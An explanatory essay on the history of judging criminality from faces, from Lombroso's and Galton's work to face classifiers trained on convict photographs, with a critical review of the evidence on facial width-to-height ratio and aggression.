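# Face measurements and criminality labels in computer vision: the return of physiognomic reasoning

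## Physiognomy, phrenology and the measurement of criminals before computers

Physiognomy is the practice of inferring character from the shape and features of the face. For most of its history, practitioners judged faces by eye. In the nineteenth century, doctors and anthropologists took measuring instruments into prisons, hoping to find bodily marks that set criminals apart. Since 2016, computer scientists have used programs that learn from photographs to pursue the same question of whether one can tell from a face that a person is a criminal.

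"Criminal" can mean three different things. It can describe someone who looks criminal, in that strangers who see the face expect that person to break the law. It can describe someone with a conviction, which records what the police, a prosecutor and a court did. It can also describe someone who has broken the law, whether or not anyone found out. Often only one or two of these meanings apply to the same person. Many offenders never go to court, courts convict some innocent people, and strangers can find a face menacing when its owner has done nothing wrong. A researcher who measures convictions and then draws conclusions about offending has made a mistake before doing any statistics.

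Two things correlate when they vary together, so that knowing one helps to predict the other. Tall adults, for example, tend to weigh more than short ones. Statisticians express the strength of a correlation as a coefficient, where 0 means no correlation, 1 means that one thing rises at a constant rate as the other rises, and −1 means that it falls at a constant rate. In any limited sample, chance alone will produce a coefficient somewhat different from 0, so a researcher has to ask how large a coefficient chance would produce before drawing conclusions. Even a large coefficient doesn't explain why the two things vary together.

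When a physical trait correlates with criminal conviction, a common reason is a confounder, a third factor tied to both. Suppose that poor children eat badly and grow up short, and that the police patrol poor districts more heavily. Convicts will then be shorter than the average citizen even if height has no bearing on conduct, and poverty is the confounder. Researchers usually address this by comparing similar groups, such as poor convicts and poor people without convictions, to see how much of the difference remains. This works only for confounders they have thought of and measured.

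A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into categories. Its developer supplies, for example, several thousand photographs labelled with the right answers, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. The developer then tests it on photographs not used in training. The program may rely on features its developer did not have in mind. Computer science teachers like to illustrate this danger with a story, which Scientific American calls apocryphal, about an American military project to train a computer to tell Russian tanks from American ones. In the usual telling, the computer did very well because the two sets of photographs differed in ways that had nothing to do with tanks.

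A label is the right answer attached to each example. Anyone can check the label "tank" by looking at the tank, but the label "criminal" nearly always records a conviction or a wanted notice. A program that reproduced it perfectly would have learned to predict convictions, which is different from predicting offences. The same problem affected nineteenth-century anthropologists who took measurements with callipers, because the "criminals" they measured were prisoners.

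### Lavater, Gall and Lombroso

The National Library of Medicine's *Promising Future, Complex Past*, an exhibition on physiognomy and artificial intelligence, traces physiognomy to ancient Greece and displays a commentary on a treatise attributed to followers of Aristotle. By the sixteenth century, scholars had dismissed the practice as occult. Johann Caspar Lavater (1741–1801), a Swiss theologian, revived it and tried to give it scientific standing by systematizing its concepts and techniques. His books and those of his imitators paired drawn portraits with judgments of character. McGill OSS's *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense*, an article from the university's science-education office, gives examples from a 1902 handbook, which treats a drooping nose as evidence of deceit and an ear squared off at the top as a sign of honesty. Each is a claim of correlation.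 Testing the claim about noses would require comparing the proportion of liars among people with and without drooping noses, using a test of lying that did not depend on the nose.

Phrenologists looked for signs of character in the skull rather than the face. The physician Franz Joseph Gall, who founded phrenology, began lecturing on it in Vienna in the 1790s. The doctrine held that the shape of the skull shows the strength of the mental faculties beneath it. It relied on four assumptions: the mind consists of separate faculties; each faculty has its own organ at a definite place on the surface of the brain; a stronger faculty has a larger organ; and the skull bulges where the organ is large. If all four were true, a phrenologist could measure a person's character by hand or with callipers. Phrenologists placed destructiveness, for example, just above the ear. Many leading physiognomists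 were also phrenologists, but physiognomy assumes only that outward appearance corresponds to inner character, whereas phrenology includes a theory of how the brain works, and experiments on brains can count against that theory.

Cesare Lombroso (1835–1909), an Italian army doctor turned psychiatrist, measured prisoners and built a discipline around the practice. He described its origin in his introduction to *Criminal Man*, a summary of his work that his daughter Gina Lombroso-Ferrero published in 1911. While studying Italian soldiers in 1864, he noticed that the badly behaved ones had more tattoos and more indecent designs, but the idea led nowhere. Two years later he started measuring the skulls of psychiatric patients, and then those of prisoners. He later carried out the post-mortem on a brigand named Vilella. At the back of the skull he found a hollow where humans normally have a small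 spine of bone, and he compared it to one found in lower animals, especially rodents. He called this "not merely an idea, but a revelation" and concluded that the criminal was an atavism, a throwback who reproduced the instincts of primitive humanity and of beasts.

Lombroso used that one skull to explain many features that he said criminals share with "savages, and apes". The facial features were enormous jaws, high cheekbones, prominent brow ridges, very large eye sockets, and ears that were either handle-shaped or attached without a free lobe. He also listed insensitivity to pain, sharp eyesight, idleness and tattooing. He extended the theory after the case of Misdea, a soldier of about twenty-one who had epileptic fits. Misdea killed eight of his officers and comrades, slept for twelve hours and seemed to remember nothing. Lombroso concluded that epilepsy caused the criminal traits that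 atavism could not explain, including facial asymmetry. He could now attribute ape-like features to atavism and irregular ones to epilepsy, so it is hard to think of an unusual face that would have counted against the theory.

Lombroso called people with certain bodily marks "born criminals", but he did not think every offender was one. His colleague Enrico Ferri persuaded him to add occasional criminals and criminals by passion, whose acts had more to do with circumstance. Lombroso-Ferrero defined the new science, criminal anthropology, broadly as the natural history of the criminal, including mind and social life as well as the body. Its distinctive programme was identifying born criminals by bodily measurements and marks. *Crime in the Body*, a textbook chapter from Open Oregon, describes how Lombroso compared the bodies of convicted men with those of Italian soldiers. Armies choose men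 partly for physique, so the two groups would probably have differed even if criminality had no connection to the body. The programme spread quickly. Havelock Ellis's *The Criminal*, which brought it to British readers in 1890, has separate sections on the skull, the face, the hair and "criminal physiognomy".

### Galton's composite photographs

Francis Galton, the English statistician and student of heredity, had meanwhile tried a method that relied less on the observer's judgement. In *Memories of my life* (1909), he recalled that Sir Edmund Du Cane, the inspector of prisons, had asked him to examine photographs of convicts and define the types of features, "if there be any", associated with different kinds of crime. Popular ideas on the subject were known to be unreliable, and Du Cane thought it deserved proper study.

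Galton averaged the faces, using a procedure described in his 1879 paper *Composite Portraits*. He made two pinholes in each photograph, placed so that the eyes lined up when the portraits hung one behind another on the same pins. He then photographed each portrait in turn on a single plate, dividing the normal exposure time equally among them. If a normal copy needed eighty seconds and there were eight portraits, each was exposed for ten seconds. Outlines that most of the faces shared came out dark and sharp, individual peculiarities left little or no trace, and the width of the blur showed how far the faces departed from their average. If violent criminals had a common physical type, this was a good way to reveal it.

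Galton began his composite portraits of criminals with men convicted of murder, manslaughter or robbery with violence, and no criminal type appeared. The composites were better looking than the men in them. Galton reported that the "special villainous irregularities" of the separate faces had gone, leaving the humanity common to them all. He put some of this down to the process, since an average of many faces is free of the blemishes of each. In 1883, he wrote more bluntly in *Description of the Composites* that his convict composites were "interesting negatively rather than positively" and that the faces in them had "no villainy written on them", though the individual men looked villainous to him, each in his own way.

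Galton kept his low opinion of convicts and described what was left in the composite as humanity "of a low type", a judgement he could not have drawn from a photograph. Another of his experiments shows a limit of his negative result. He took portraits of 56 women with the same disease, sorted them into 20 with thinner features and 36 with thicker ones, and made a composite of each group. The two composites looked much alike, even though he had chosen the groups to contrast, because most of the faces were near the middle of the range. Averaging can therefore hide a real difference between groups. The convict composites are strong evidence against Lombroso's born criminal, whose jaws and brow ridges should have been visible in the composites if most violent prisoners had them, but weaker evidence against a slight statistical tendency for criminals' faces to differ.

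### Goring's comparison of English convicts

Detecting a faint tendency requires numerical data, large samples and a comparison with people who have no convictions. According to his daughter's contribution to *Charles Goring's The English Convict*, a symposium of 1914, Lombroso proposed such a test at a congress in Paris in 1889. A committee drawn from both sides of the dispute would examine 100 born criminals, 100 people with criminal tendencies and 100 normal people, and he promised to retract if the groups proved identical. The congress agreed, but the committee never did the work, on the ground that nobody could sort people into the three classes with certainty. Lombroso considered this an excuse, but it was a serious difficulty, and every later study has avoided it by relying on the courts to classify people.

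English prison doctors took up the challenge. Dr Griffiths of Parkhurst prison, who was sympathetic to Lombroso, started an inquiry that was to cover 3,000 convicts. The measuring began in 1901, according to *Head of the Convict*, a 1913 newspaper report archived by Papers Past. Charles Goring, who was not sympathetic to Lombroso, took over two years later. He worked on the figures for about a decade with help from the statistician Karl Pearson and his laboratory, and the government published them as *The English Convict* (1913).

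Driver (1957), in *Pioneers in Criminology XIV*, gives the fullest short account of the design. Goring had data on 96 traits of more than 3,000 convicts. He objected less to Lombroso's findings than to the way Lombroso had reached them. Criminal anthropologists judged anomalies by eye, he complained, and so could not reproduce each other's results; to make the point he set a composite of 30 imagined portraits of criminals beside one of 30 photographed criminals, and the two differed markedly. They also treated any large departure from the average as an abnormality, when in any population some people will have large jaws. (Lombroso did own instruments, and *Criminal Man* has pictures of several. The complaint holds for features such as the set of an ear, which an observer simply declares to be odd.)

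Because Goring had few measurements of people outside prison, most of his comparisons were between convicts. He reasoned that if an inborn tendency to crime left marks on the body, the marks should vary with the kind of crime and grow stronger with the number of convictions and the share of a man's life spent in prison. He correlated 37 physical traits with type of offence, and only six gave coefficients above 0.15. The average coefficient was 0.107, compared with 0.075 expected by chance. Frequency and length of imprisonment had no connection with the only five traits he checked against them: height, weight, head circumference, the distance between the eyes and the ratio of head breadth to head length.

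For some traits, Goring could make the most important comparison, between convicts and non-convicts. His non-convicts were students at Cambridge, at Oxford and in Scotland, schoolboys, London professors, patients in Scottish asylums, German recruits and British Royal Engineers. *English Convict*, another report of 1913 in Papers Past, quotes some of the results. Convicts and Cambridge students had the same average head length, and their head breadths differed by one millimetre. The convicts matched the staff of University College in head height. Goring remarked that an undergraduate's head measurements were a better guide to whether he attended an English or a Scottish university than to whether he would become a professor or a felon. However, the Royal Engineers had slightly larger head contours than the convicts.

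Critics objected to these comparison groups because students and professors do not come from the communities that fill prisons, and because different people had measured them by different techniques. The complaint is fair, but well-fed young men from the upper classes ought to differ from convicts more than the convicts' own neighbours would, so a poor choice of comparison group should have exaggerated the differences in head measurements. That Goring still found almost no difference makes his result on heads more convincing. A better objection is that he adjusted his figures for age, height, class and intelligence. If low intelligence and crime share a bodily cause, adjusting for intelligence removed part of what he was looking for.

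Convicts were still shorter and lighter than the general population, apart from those convicted of fraud. Thieves and burglars, who made up 90 per cent of the total, were slight in build, and violent offenders were stronger than the other convicts. Goring called these differences "the sole facts at the basis of criminal anthropology" and explained them by selection. The average policeman is taller than the average citizen because the police turn short men away. Similarly, he thought, a weak man is less likely to escape arrest, and prisoners come mostly from classes whose members are shorter to begin with. The height of convicts also differed between England, Scotland and New South Wales, which it should not have done if small stature itself made men into thieves.

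The other difference Goring reported was in intelligence, which had a correlation of 0.66 with criminality. This figure is much less reliable than his head measurements because it was not based on test scores. Although the Binet test was already available, the investigators rated each prisoner by impression as intelligent, slightly intelligent, weak-minded or imbecile. Goring then compared these ratings with a Royal Commission's survey of the general public. A prison doctor's impression of a prisoner is very close to what physiognomists had been recording.

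In the 1914 symposium, Gina Lombroso-Ferrero claimed that Goring's book supported Lombroso's theory. She wrote that Goring had conceded that convicts were physically and mentally defective, that the choice between "defective" and "abnormal" was a quibble over words, and that he was more Lombrosian than Lombroso. She had a point about heredity, since Goring believed in an inborn "criminal diathesis", a predisposition present in everybody and strong in some. But his finding that convicts were shorter and lighter did not support a theory about jaws, cheekbones and ears.

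### Hooton's revival of 1939

Twenty-six years later, the Harvard anthropologist Earnest Hooton returned to the question with far more data. His survey covered prisoners in ten American states. According to the National Academy of Sciences (2024) memoir of Hooton, IBM punched cards and a mechanical sorter made the analysis possible. Snodgrasse (1951), in *Crime and the Constitution Human*, breaks down the 17,076 people surveyed: 10,953 inmates of prisons and reformatories, 2,004 from county jails, smaller groups from institutions for the criminally insane and for "defective delinquents", and 3,203 civilians, of whom 1,227 were insane. For each person, Hooton's team took 22 measurements, calculated 13 ratios and recorded dozens of features by inspection. He defined a criminal as a person under sentence in a penal institution for an antisocial act, so the label depended on conviction and imprisonment.

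The central comparison was between 4,212 white offenders born in America to American-born parents and 313 civilians. The offenders had the smaller average in 17 of 19 measurements. On average, they were 11.7 pounds lighter, one centimetre shorter and 3.8 years younger, and several of their head and face measurements were 0.8 to 6.6 millimetres smaller. Their faces were shorter, their noses were broader for their height, and their ears were small. Their jaws were narrow, whereas Lombroso had described criminals as having enormous jaws.

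Hooton also sorted his prisoners by offence and was puzzled to find that bootleggers persistently had broad noses and short faces with flaring jaw angles, while rapists had narrow foreheads and pinched noses. Ten offence groups and some 32 bodily characteristics give about 320 comparisons, and a few of those will look striking by chance. He denied that any fixed combination of features would identify a criminal. But he concluded, as strongly as Lombroso ever had, that criminals are "organically inferior" and that the inferiority is mostly inherited.

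The 313 civilians were a poor control group. Of these, 146 were Nashville firemen and 167 were Massachusetts civilians, most of them militiamen. Fire brigades and militias recruit fit, sturdy men, so Hooton had the same problem that Goring described with his policemen. The two places also did not represent the nine largely southern and western states where most of the prisoners lived. Snodgrasse adds that a sound control group would have been much larger and would have matched the prisoners in ancestry, age, region and social position. Hooton knew that his controls were weak and tried to correct for it statistically, but it is much harder to correct for occupation than for age.

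In 1929, however, two researchers had found that convicts in Illinois were more robust than the average First World War draftee, even with age held constant. If prisoners seem puny compared with firemen but sturdy compared with draftees, much of the result comes from the choice of comparison group.

Critics objected more to Hooton's interpretation than to his sampling. In *Crime and the Anthropologist*, a 1940 critique reprinted in 1984, the sociologist Robert Merton and the anthropologist Ashley Montagu argued that he had taken whatever bodily traits distinguished prisoners from civilians, called them inferior because prisoners had them, and then explained crime by the inferiority. He had gathered exhaustive biological data but had not systematically studied the social, economic and cultural differences between his samples. Snodgrasse notes that, to students of human growth, most of the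 traits Hooton called inferior looked like signs of stunted growth, which poverty and poor diet can cause as well as heredity. Hooton dismissed environment as "the universal alibi for failure", yet he conceded that a depressed environment explained much of the crime among Black Americans, an exception that fits poorly with the rest of his theory. A later survey asked 45 researchers on crime and delinquency to rank the ten studies that had added most to knowledge of the field, and Hooton's was not among them.

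### Race and eugenics

Nearly everyone in this field used the same measurements to rank races. Lombroso's theory required such a ranking because it held that criminals were throwbacks to an earlier human type, which he thought "primitive races" still resembled. He therefore treated features common in colonised peoples as signs of danger in an Italian. Galton made composites of Jewish schoolboys and Royal Engineers as well as convicts. Burbridge's *Francis Galton Family Composite* describes the series as dividing society into distinct groups on the assumption that the face is a sign of moral and intellectual faculties. Hooton used height and the proportions of the head and nose to divide 5,689 white prisoners into nine racial types, from "Pure Nordic" to "Pure Mediterranean", and concluded that race was "definitely associated with choice of crime".

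The practical proposals followed from the belief that the marks were hereditary. Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving human stock by favouring some lines of descent over others. Goring, who had done more than anyone to discredit the criminal face, thought the real cure for crime was to regulate reproduction by people with feeble-mindedness, epilepsy, insanity or "defective social instinct". His example shows that refuting the facial marks did not by itself remove the wish to sort people by inherited worth. According to an article carried by the History News Network, Lombroso wanted schools to separate children he judged inferior, based on face and body measurements, from their "better-endowed companions". The National Library of Medicine's exhibition includes a photograph from the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute of Anthropology, Human Heredity, and Eugenics in Germany that shows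 a man being measured to determine his race.

### Is "phrenology" the right word?

In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang reported that they had trained a classifier to distinguish convicts from other people by their faces. The AI researcher Kate Crawford called their paper "literal phrenology", and people have used the word "phrenology" for such systems since. The philosopher Catherine Stinson thinks the word is a poor choice. Her essay first appeared in the magazine Aeon in 2020, and The Next Web republished it in 2021 as *What facial recognition and the racist pseudoscience of phrenology have in common*.

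Stinson objects that the insult "phrenology" leaves the charge unclear. A critic who uses it may mean that the method does not work, or that using it would be wrong even if it did. The history does not resolve this, because people in the nineteenth century rejected phrenology for reasons that few would accept now. Religious opponents thought it heretical to divide the mind among parts of the brain, because they believed the soul was a unity. The most influential scientific objection came from the French physician Jean Pierre Flourens, who damaged the brains of rabbits and pigeons and concluded that mental functions are spread throughout the brain. Later work discredited his results, and neuroscientists now take it for granted that particular circuits serve particular functions. Few contemporaries saw a serious moral problem in judging a person's intellect and character by the head, which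 is what offends people today. Stinson wants critics to state the harm instead. False accusations would fall on people who resemble those already convicted, many of them from communities that the police already watch too closely.

Stinson is right that the word is a poor argument, but her own empirical argument also has a weakness. She writes that Galton and Lombroso looked for criminal features and failed, and that if there were any to find, one of the many who tried would presumably have found them. Composites and callipers are crude tools, however, and a defender of the new systems can always reply that a neural network detects patterns too fine for either. Hooton, moreover, did find differences. Critics discredited his conclusions by identifying other possible sources of those differences, and the same kind of criticism applies to computer systems. One possible source, which Stinson herself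 describes, is that police, judges and juries form impressions of a suspect's face, so a "criminal" appearance can help bring about the conviction that a researcher later uses as the label.

The comparison with the older doctrines is partly right. Face classifiers share physiognomy's inference from how a face looks to what the person is like, which is why Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson prefer the term "physiognomic AI" in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The classifiers have no counterpart to phrenology's theory of the brain, and their makers need no theory of how character would come to show in a face. The resemblance to phrenology is in its followers' trust that measuring a head would give an objective verdict on the person. Galton praised his composites for their "mechanical precision", and Stark and Hutson call the present systems "the automation of the caliper". The measurements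 of the head are precise, but that does not make the label "criminal", which a person assigned, precise as well.

The precedent for the design of Wu and Zhang's experiment is criminal anthropology. Lavater and Gall could judge a single head, but Lombroso, Goring and Hooton needed to compare prisoners with a second group, which they recruited wherever they could, in a barracks, a university or a fire station. Wu and Zhang compared photographs of convicts with pictures that, by Stinson's account, came from work websites.

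## Facial width-to-height ratio and cheekbone measures: how they are taken and what they predict

When Wu and Zhang gave their classifier whole photographs, psychologists had already spent eight years on the simpler idea that the ratio of two distances on a man's face is correlated with how aggressively he behaves. Interest in short, wide faces goes back further. Lombroso listed high cheekbones as a mark of criminality, and Hooton's prisoners had shorter faces than the firemen and militiamen he compared them with. The modern ratio is a good test of the claim that the shape of a face predicts conduct, because anyone can repeat the measurement and researchers have compared it with fouls, cheating and violence as well as convictions.

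### How researchers take the measurements

To calculate the facial width-to-height ratio (fWHR), researchers measure how wide a face is and divide the result by how tall its upper part is. The width is the distance between the left and right zygion, the outermost points of the cheekbones. The height is the distance from the top of the upper lip to the brow.

fWHR = width between the cheekbones ÷ height from upper lip to brow

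Because skulls have no lips or eyebrows, anthropologists who study them measure height from the nasion, where the nose meets the forehead, to the prosthion, on the upper jaw just above the front teeth. The facial width-to-height ratio in men is typically between 1.5 and 2.5, according to *E-perceptions and Business 'Mating'*, an article on business portraits.

A man whose face is 140 mm wide and whose upper face is 75 mm high has a ratio of 140/75, or 1.87. If the person measuring him places the lip landmark slightly too high and records a height of 72.75 mm, which is 3 per cent too short, the ratio becomes 1.92. This increase of almost 0.06 is about the same as the difference between men and women in the study that started this line of research, *In your face* (Carré and McCormick, 2008), which found averages of 1.86 for the men and 1.80 for the women in photographs of 88 students. The standard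 deviation among the men, a measure of how far individuals typically lie from the average, was about 0.13, so a 3 per cent error shifts a man's ratio by nearly half a standard deviation.

People who measure the same photograph usually get similar ratios. In Carré and McCormick's study, the ratios that different raters obtained correlated at 0.985. This suggests that the raters measured consistently, but it can't reveal a fault in a photograph, because the fault would affect every rater's measurement.

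Researchers also disagree about where the height should begin and end. Jones, Kordsmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Updating evidence on facial metrics*, calculated five versions of the ratio for 1,949 photographs. The height ran from the brow, the upper eyelid or the nasion to the upper lip, the line where the lips meet or the chin. The versions correlated with each other at between 0.69 and 0.97, so they rank people similarly, but their averages are not interchangeable. Summersby, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking sexual dimorphism of facial width-to-height ratio across the lifespan*, used a program to measure 17,607 Australian passport photographs, with the eyelid instead of the brow as the top of the height and the width taken at the temples. Their average was 2.18, compared with 1.86 for the Canadian students, but because the measurements differ, this is not evidence that Australians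 have broader faces. Jones and colleagues add that a choice of definitions gives researchers several chances to find a publishable result.

The Chicago Face Database, a set of standardised portraits whose sitters stated their own race and gender, also records two cheekbone measures. Cheekbone height is the distance from the cheekbone down to the chin, divided by the length of the face. Cheekbone prominence is the width of the face at the cheekbones minus its width at the mouth, also divided by the length of the face. A face 190 mm long that is 140 mm wide at the cheekbones and 115 mm wide at the mouth has a prominence of 25/190, or 0.13. Despite its name, prominence measures how much the face tapers when seen from the front, not how far the cheekbones project forward. A person who gains weight around the mouth will therefore have a lower prominence even if the cheekbones have not changed.

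*Sexually Dimorphic Faciometrics in Black Racial Groups*, a study of faces from early adulthood to late middle age, treats cheekbone prominence and fWHR as separate measures, and one should not be substituted for the other. The studies of behaviour described below used fWHR or the shape of the whole face, so they do not support the claim that high or prominent cheekbones alone are associated with aggression or crime. This matters because researchers have since correlated the database's cheekbone measures with the outputs of image-text models.

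### What moves the ratio besides bone

Most studies measure fWHR from photographs, where a tilted head distorts the ratio. Lifting or lowering the chin makes the face look shorter but no narrower, so the ratio goes up. For a flat surface, a tilt of 14 degrees shortens the height by 3 per cent, which is the error in the example above, but the exact figure for a face depends on how far the lips and brow project. Turning the head to one side makes the face look narrower instead and lowers the ratio. Carré and McCormick discarded two pictures of professional hockey players for this reason. They also acknowledged that aggressive men might tend to tilt their heads back for the camera.

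The distance to the camera also affects the ratio. The outer edges of the cheekbones are further from the lens than the brow and lips are, so the face looks narrower relative to its height. If they are five centimetres further back, a photograph taken from half a metre reduces the relative width by 9 per cent, and a true ratio of 1.87 becomes 1.70. From two metres, the loss is only about 2 per cent and the ratio is 1.82. Photographers stand further away when they use a lens with a long focal length, so the choice of lens affects the measurement. Jones and colleagues compared their photographs with an earlier experiment on focal length and found that the difference between the sexes was smaller than the difference a lens can make in one person.

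Facial expression changes the measured height. An angry person lowers the brow and raises the upper lip, which brings the two landmarks closer together. Carré and McCormick noted this and suggested it as one reason people might find wide faces threatening even at rest. Expression is also a source of error in their study, since some of the university hockey players were smiling in their team website photos.

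Body fat widens the face, which raises the ratio. In the photographs that Jones and colleagues analysed, among people of the same height and sex, those one standard deviation heavier than average had a ratio 0.048 higher. People one standard deviation taller had a ratio 0.042 lower. Both effects were slightly larger than the difference between men and women. This was a problem for the theory because part of fWHR's appeal was that it supposedly did not depend on body size.

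The ratio also tends to fall with age. Summersby and colleagues compared two passport photographs of each of 510 people, taken 11 years apart on average, and found that the earlier and later ratios correlated at about 0.6. They call this a strong correlation and conclude that the ratio is relatively stable. Broad-faced people do mostly remain broad-faced, but a correlation of 0.6 still allows considerable changes in how people rank relative to one another, even in passport photographs, which have strict rules about pose and expression.

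Measurement errors unrelated to behaviour, such as those from a careless choice of lens, make a real correlation look weaker than it is. Errors that vary with behaviour can also create a false correlation. If combative men lift their chins, or if the heavier men in a team commit more fouls, the ratio will correlate with aggression even if bone width has no connection to it. A large sample reduces the uncertainty due to chance but does not correct this second kind of error.

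Better photography can remove some of the measurement error. Kleisner, Štěrbová and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported aggressiveness does not follow facial masculinization in diverse South Asian populations*, used one photographer, one 85 mm lens and a fixed distance of 125 cm for everyone. They took three or four pictures of each person and kept the one in which the head was straightest. Few studies that used portraits from sports or company websites could have done this.

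### The evolutionary hypothesis

Researchers expected a link between cheekbones and aggression because of evidence from skulls. In 2007, Eleanor Weston and her colleagues reported that, from puberty onwards, male faces become wider across the cheekbones than female faces without a matching difference in the height of the upper face, so men end up with a higher ratio. Skull growth at puberty depends partly on testosterone. Köllner, Janson and Schultheiss (2018), in *Sexual Dimorphism of Facial Width-to-Height Ratio in Human Skulls and Faces*, note that many researchers treat the ratio as a marker of testosterone at that age.

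Carré and McCormick extended the argument from facial bones to behaviour. Testosterone in adolescence also affects the developing nervous system. If boys with more of it develop both wider faces and more aggressive dispositions, the ratio should predict aggression among men. They suggested that the face might be an "honest signal", a biologists' term for a trait that reliably indicates something about its owner to rivals or mates, as antler size may in stags. Natural selection would then also have favoured people who could judge aggressiveness from the face.

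This explanation holds only if men have higher ratios than women, and the evidence for that has weakened as samples have grown. Among Carré and McCormick's students, the gap between men and women was half a standard deviation. Geniole, Denson and colleagues (2015) pooled the available studies in *Evidence from Meta-Analyses of the Facial Width-to-Height Ratio* and found a gap of 0.11 of a standard deviation. In the Australian passport photographs, men had slightly higher ratios only between the ages of 27 and 40, and women did after 48. Jones and colleagues found higher ratios in women on all five definitions. They estimated that a man has a 32 per cent chance of having a higher ratio than a woman of the same height and weight. Rostovtseva, Butovskaya and colleagues (2025) describe the same reversal among the Buryats of Siberia in *«Inversed» Sexual Dimorphism of the Upper Facial Width to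 Height Ratio*.

The largest study of bone found similar results, so the use of photographs does not explain all of this. Gómez-Valdés, Hünemeier and colleagues (2013), in *Lack of Support for the Association between Facial Shape and Aggression*, assembled measurements of 4,960 people from 94 populations, mostly from dried skulls. Men had significantly higher ratios in only seven of 89 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about two, and none of the seven survived a correction for the number of tests. Men did have higher ratios, as expected, in a separate collection of skulls from the Austrian village of Hallstatt. Parish registers record how many children each of these villagers raised, which allowed a more direct test of the theory. Among 179 men, the ratio accounted for about 0.02 per cent of the variation in the number of children raised.

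Men have wider faces than women, by about half a standard deviation at a given height and weight in Jones and colleagues' data. Men's faces are evidently also longer, which cancels the difference in the width-to-height ratio. Jones and colleagues would therefore like researchers to study width by itself.

The ratio could still predict aggression for some other reason, such as body weight, even if the evolutionary explanation is wrong. But that explanation was the main reason to expect a correlation, so without it researchers should want stronger evidence before they believe the correlation exists.

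### Students and hockey players

Carré and McCormick measured aggression with a computer game. Each student believed the opponent was another student of the same sex, but it was a program. Pressing the first button a hundred times earned a point worth money. Pressing the second ten times took a point from the opponent, and pressing the third ten times protected the player's own points for a while. Every so often, the program appeared to steal a point. Players did not keep the points they took and used up time taking them, so the researchers counted presses of the second button as retaliation.

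The ratio correlated with these presses at 0.38 among the 37 men, but there was no such link among the 51 women. The researchers then measured aggression in ice hockey players by their penalty minutes per game. The correlation was 0.54 for 21 players at their university and 0.30 for 112 professionals from Canada's six teams in the National Hockey League. It was positive within each of the six teams, which lends the finding some support.

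The samples were small. With 37 people, a correlation of 0.38 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.06 and 0.63. Statistically significant results from small samples can also exaggerate weak correlations. By convention, a correlation is significant if chance would produce one at least as strong less than one time in twenty when there is no link. With 37 people, it has to reach about 0.33. If the true correlation were 0.1, a study of this size would produce a significant result roughly one time in eleven, and that result would exaggerate the correlation at least threefold. A study needs nearly 800 people to have a good chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.1.

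Later studies of hockey players found correlations of about that size between the ratio and penalties. *Men's Facial Width-to-Height Ratio Predicts Aggression* (Haselhuhn, Ormiston and Wong, 2015) lists a correlation of 0.06 from a study of about 500 professionals and 0.08 from another study of 868 players. The first study, by Robert Deaner and his colleagues, concluded that body weight predicts aggression among professional players and the ratio does not. Heavy men have wider faces and may do more of the hitting. Weight is a confounder here, as poverty was for the height of convicts.

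Penalties are also a weak measure because they depend on what referees see and decide to punish. Most observers find broad-faced players more threatening, and if referees do too, their bias could explain some of the correlation between facial width and penalties.

### Pooling the studies

Haselhuhn and colleagues combined 19 studies of men, with a reported total of 4,327 participants, in a meta-analysis, which gives larger studies more weight. The average correlation between facial width-to-height ratio and aggression was 0.11, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.14. They concluded that the ratio predicts aggression weakly but reliably. Their meta-analysis is the best summary of the evidence in favour, but there are three reasons to think the estimate is too high.

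Alongside fights and retaliation, the researchers included outcomes only loosely related to aggression, such as cheating, lying in a negotiation, and corporate financial misconduct, which was compared with the chief executive's facial measurements. They also counted as support a study that found narrow-faced men were more likely to be killed in violence at close quarters. Restricting the analysis to direct measures of aggression left the average at 0.11, so including the other outcomes weakens the result less than one might expect.

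The size of the studies is more worrying. The average correlation was 0.21 in laboratory experiments, which had about 67 participants each, and 0.09 in studies of behaviour outside the laboratory, which had nearly 400 each. When small studies report larger effects than big ones, the usual suspicion is that other small studies found nothing and went unpublished. Haselhuhn and colleagues checked their data for this pattern and concluded that small studies with null or negative results seemed to be missing. They asked 41 researchers for unpublished work and received none.

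They also calculated that it would take about 22 further studies with null results to halve their estimate, and thought that so many were unlikely to exist. This is less reassuring than it seems, because far fewer would be needed to lower the estimate from 0.11 to 0.08.

The third problem is body size. A meta-analysis averages the correlations as reported, so if weight inflated the original correlations, it also inflates the average. The narrow margin of error does not account for this bias.

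Two years later, Michal Kosinski published a much larger test, which used facial measurements and questionnaire answers from 137,163 people. He compared the ratio with 55 psychological scales, including impulsiveness, sense of fairness and the standard dimensions of personality, and found no substantial link with any of them. In a sample of that size, chance correlations are smaller than 0.01, so the study was unlikely to miss any but a very small link. The Association for Psychological Science's *Do Broader Faces Signal Antisocial Traits?* reports Kosinski's own reservations that people had described themselves and that the program that measured their faces was very good but not perfect. He still expects faces to be linked with psychological traits, but in ways more complicated than a single ratio.

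Self-reports are a serious limitation in studies of bad behaviour, so *A Case of Evolutionary Mismatch?* surveyed more than 1,000 business executives and people who knew them well. It found very little evidence that facial width-to-height ratio predicted antisocial tendencies, even when other people described the executives.

*Two "faces" of e-sports players* (Xu, Li and Lin, 2025) also found no link between the ratio and aggressive play among 954 professional players of the video game League of Legends. This is weak evidence, because the study measured aggression by kills and gold earned, which depend mainly on a player's position in the team and reflect skill more than temper. A 2026 study by Kleisner and colleagues provides better evidence. They gave a 29-question test of aggression to 1,478 people in 16 populations, mostly in South Asia, and used dozens of landmarks on each face to calculate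 how masculine its overall shape was. Masculine-looking people of either sex did not describe themselves as more aggressive than others in their own population. However, the study did not test fWHR itself, and an assistant read the questions aloud to people who could not read, which may have made some of them less frank.

Kleisner and colleagues also found that average aggression was correlated with average face shape across populations, accounting for 2 to 4 per cent of the variation in shape, but they found no such link within populations. Faces differ somewhat between populations because of ancestry, and answers to questions about anger differ because of culture or translation. Someone who pooled all 16 groups without considering their origins could have wrongly concluded that aggression is visible in the face.

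### Prisoners in Mexico City

Gómez-Valdés and colleagues applied the ratio to convicted criminals, with a design close to Goring's. They used cranial measurements of men held in the Mexico City penitentiary for homicide, robbery or minor offences. If wider faces are associated with violence, the killers should have had the highest ratios and the petty offenders the lowest. They also compared the prisoners with a random sample of unconvicted men from the same urban population, a control group that Goring and Hooton both lacked.

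The prisoners, whatever their crime, did not have significantly higher facial width-to-height ratios than the other men. Kleisner and colleagues point out that the average was higher in the general population than among the men convicted of homicide.

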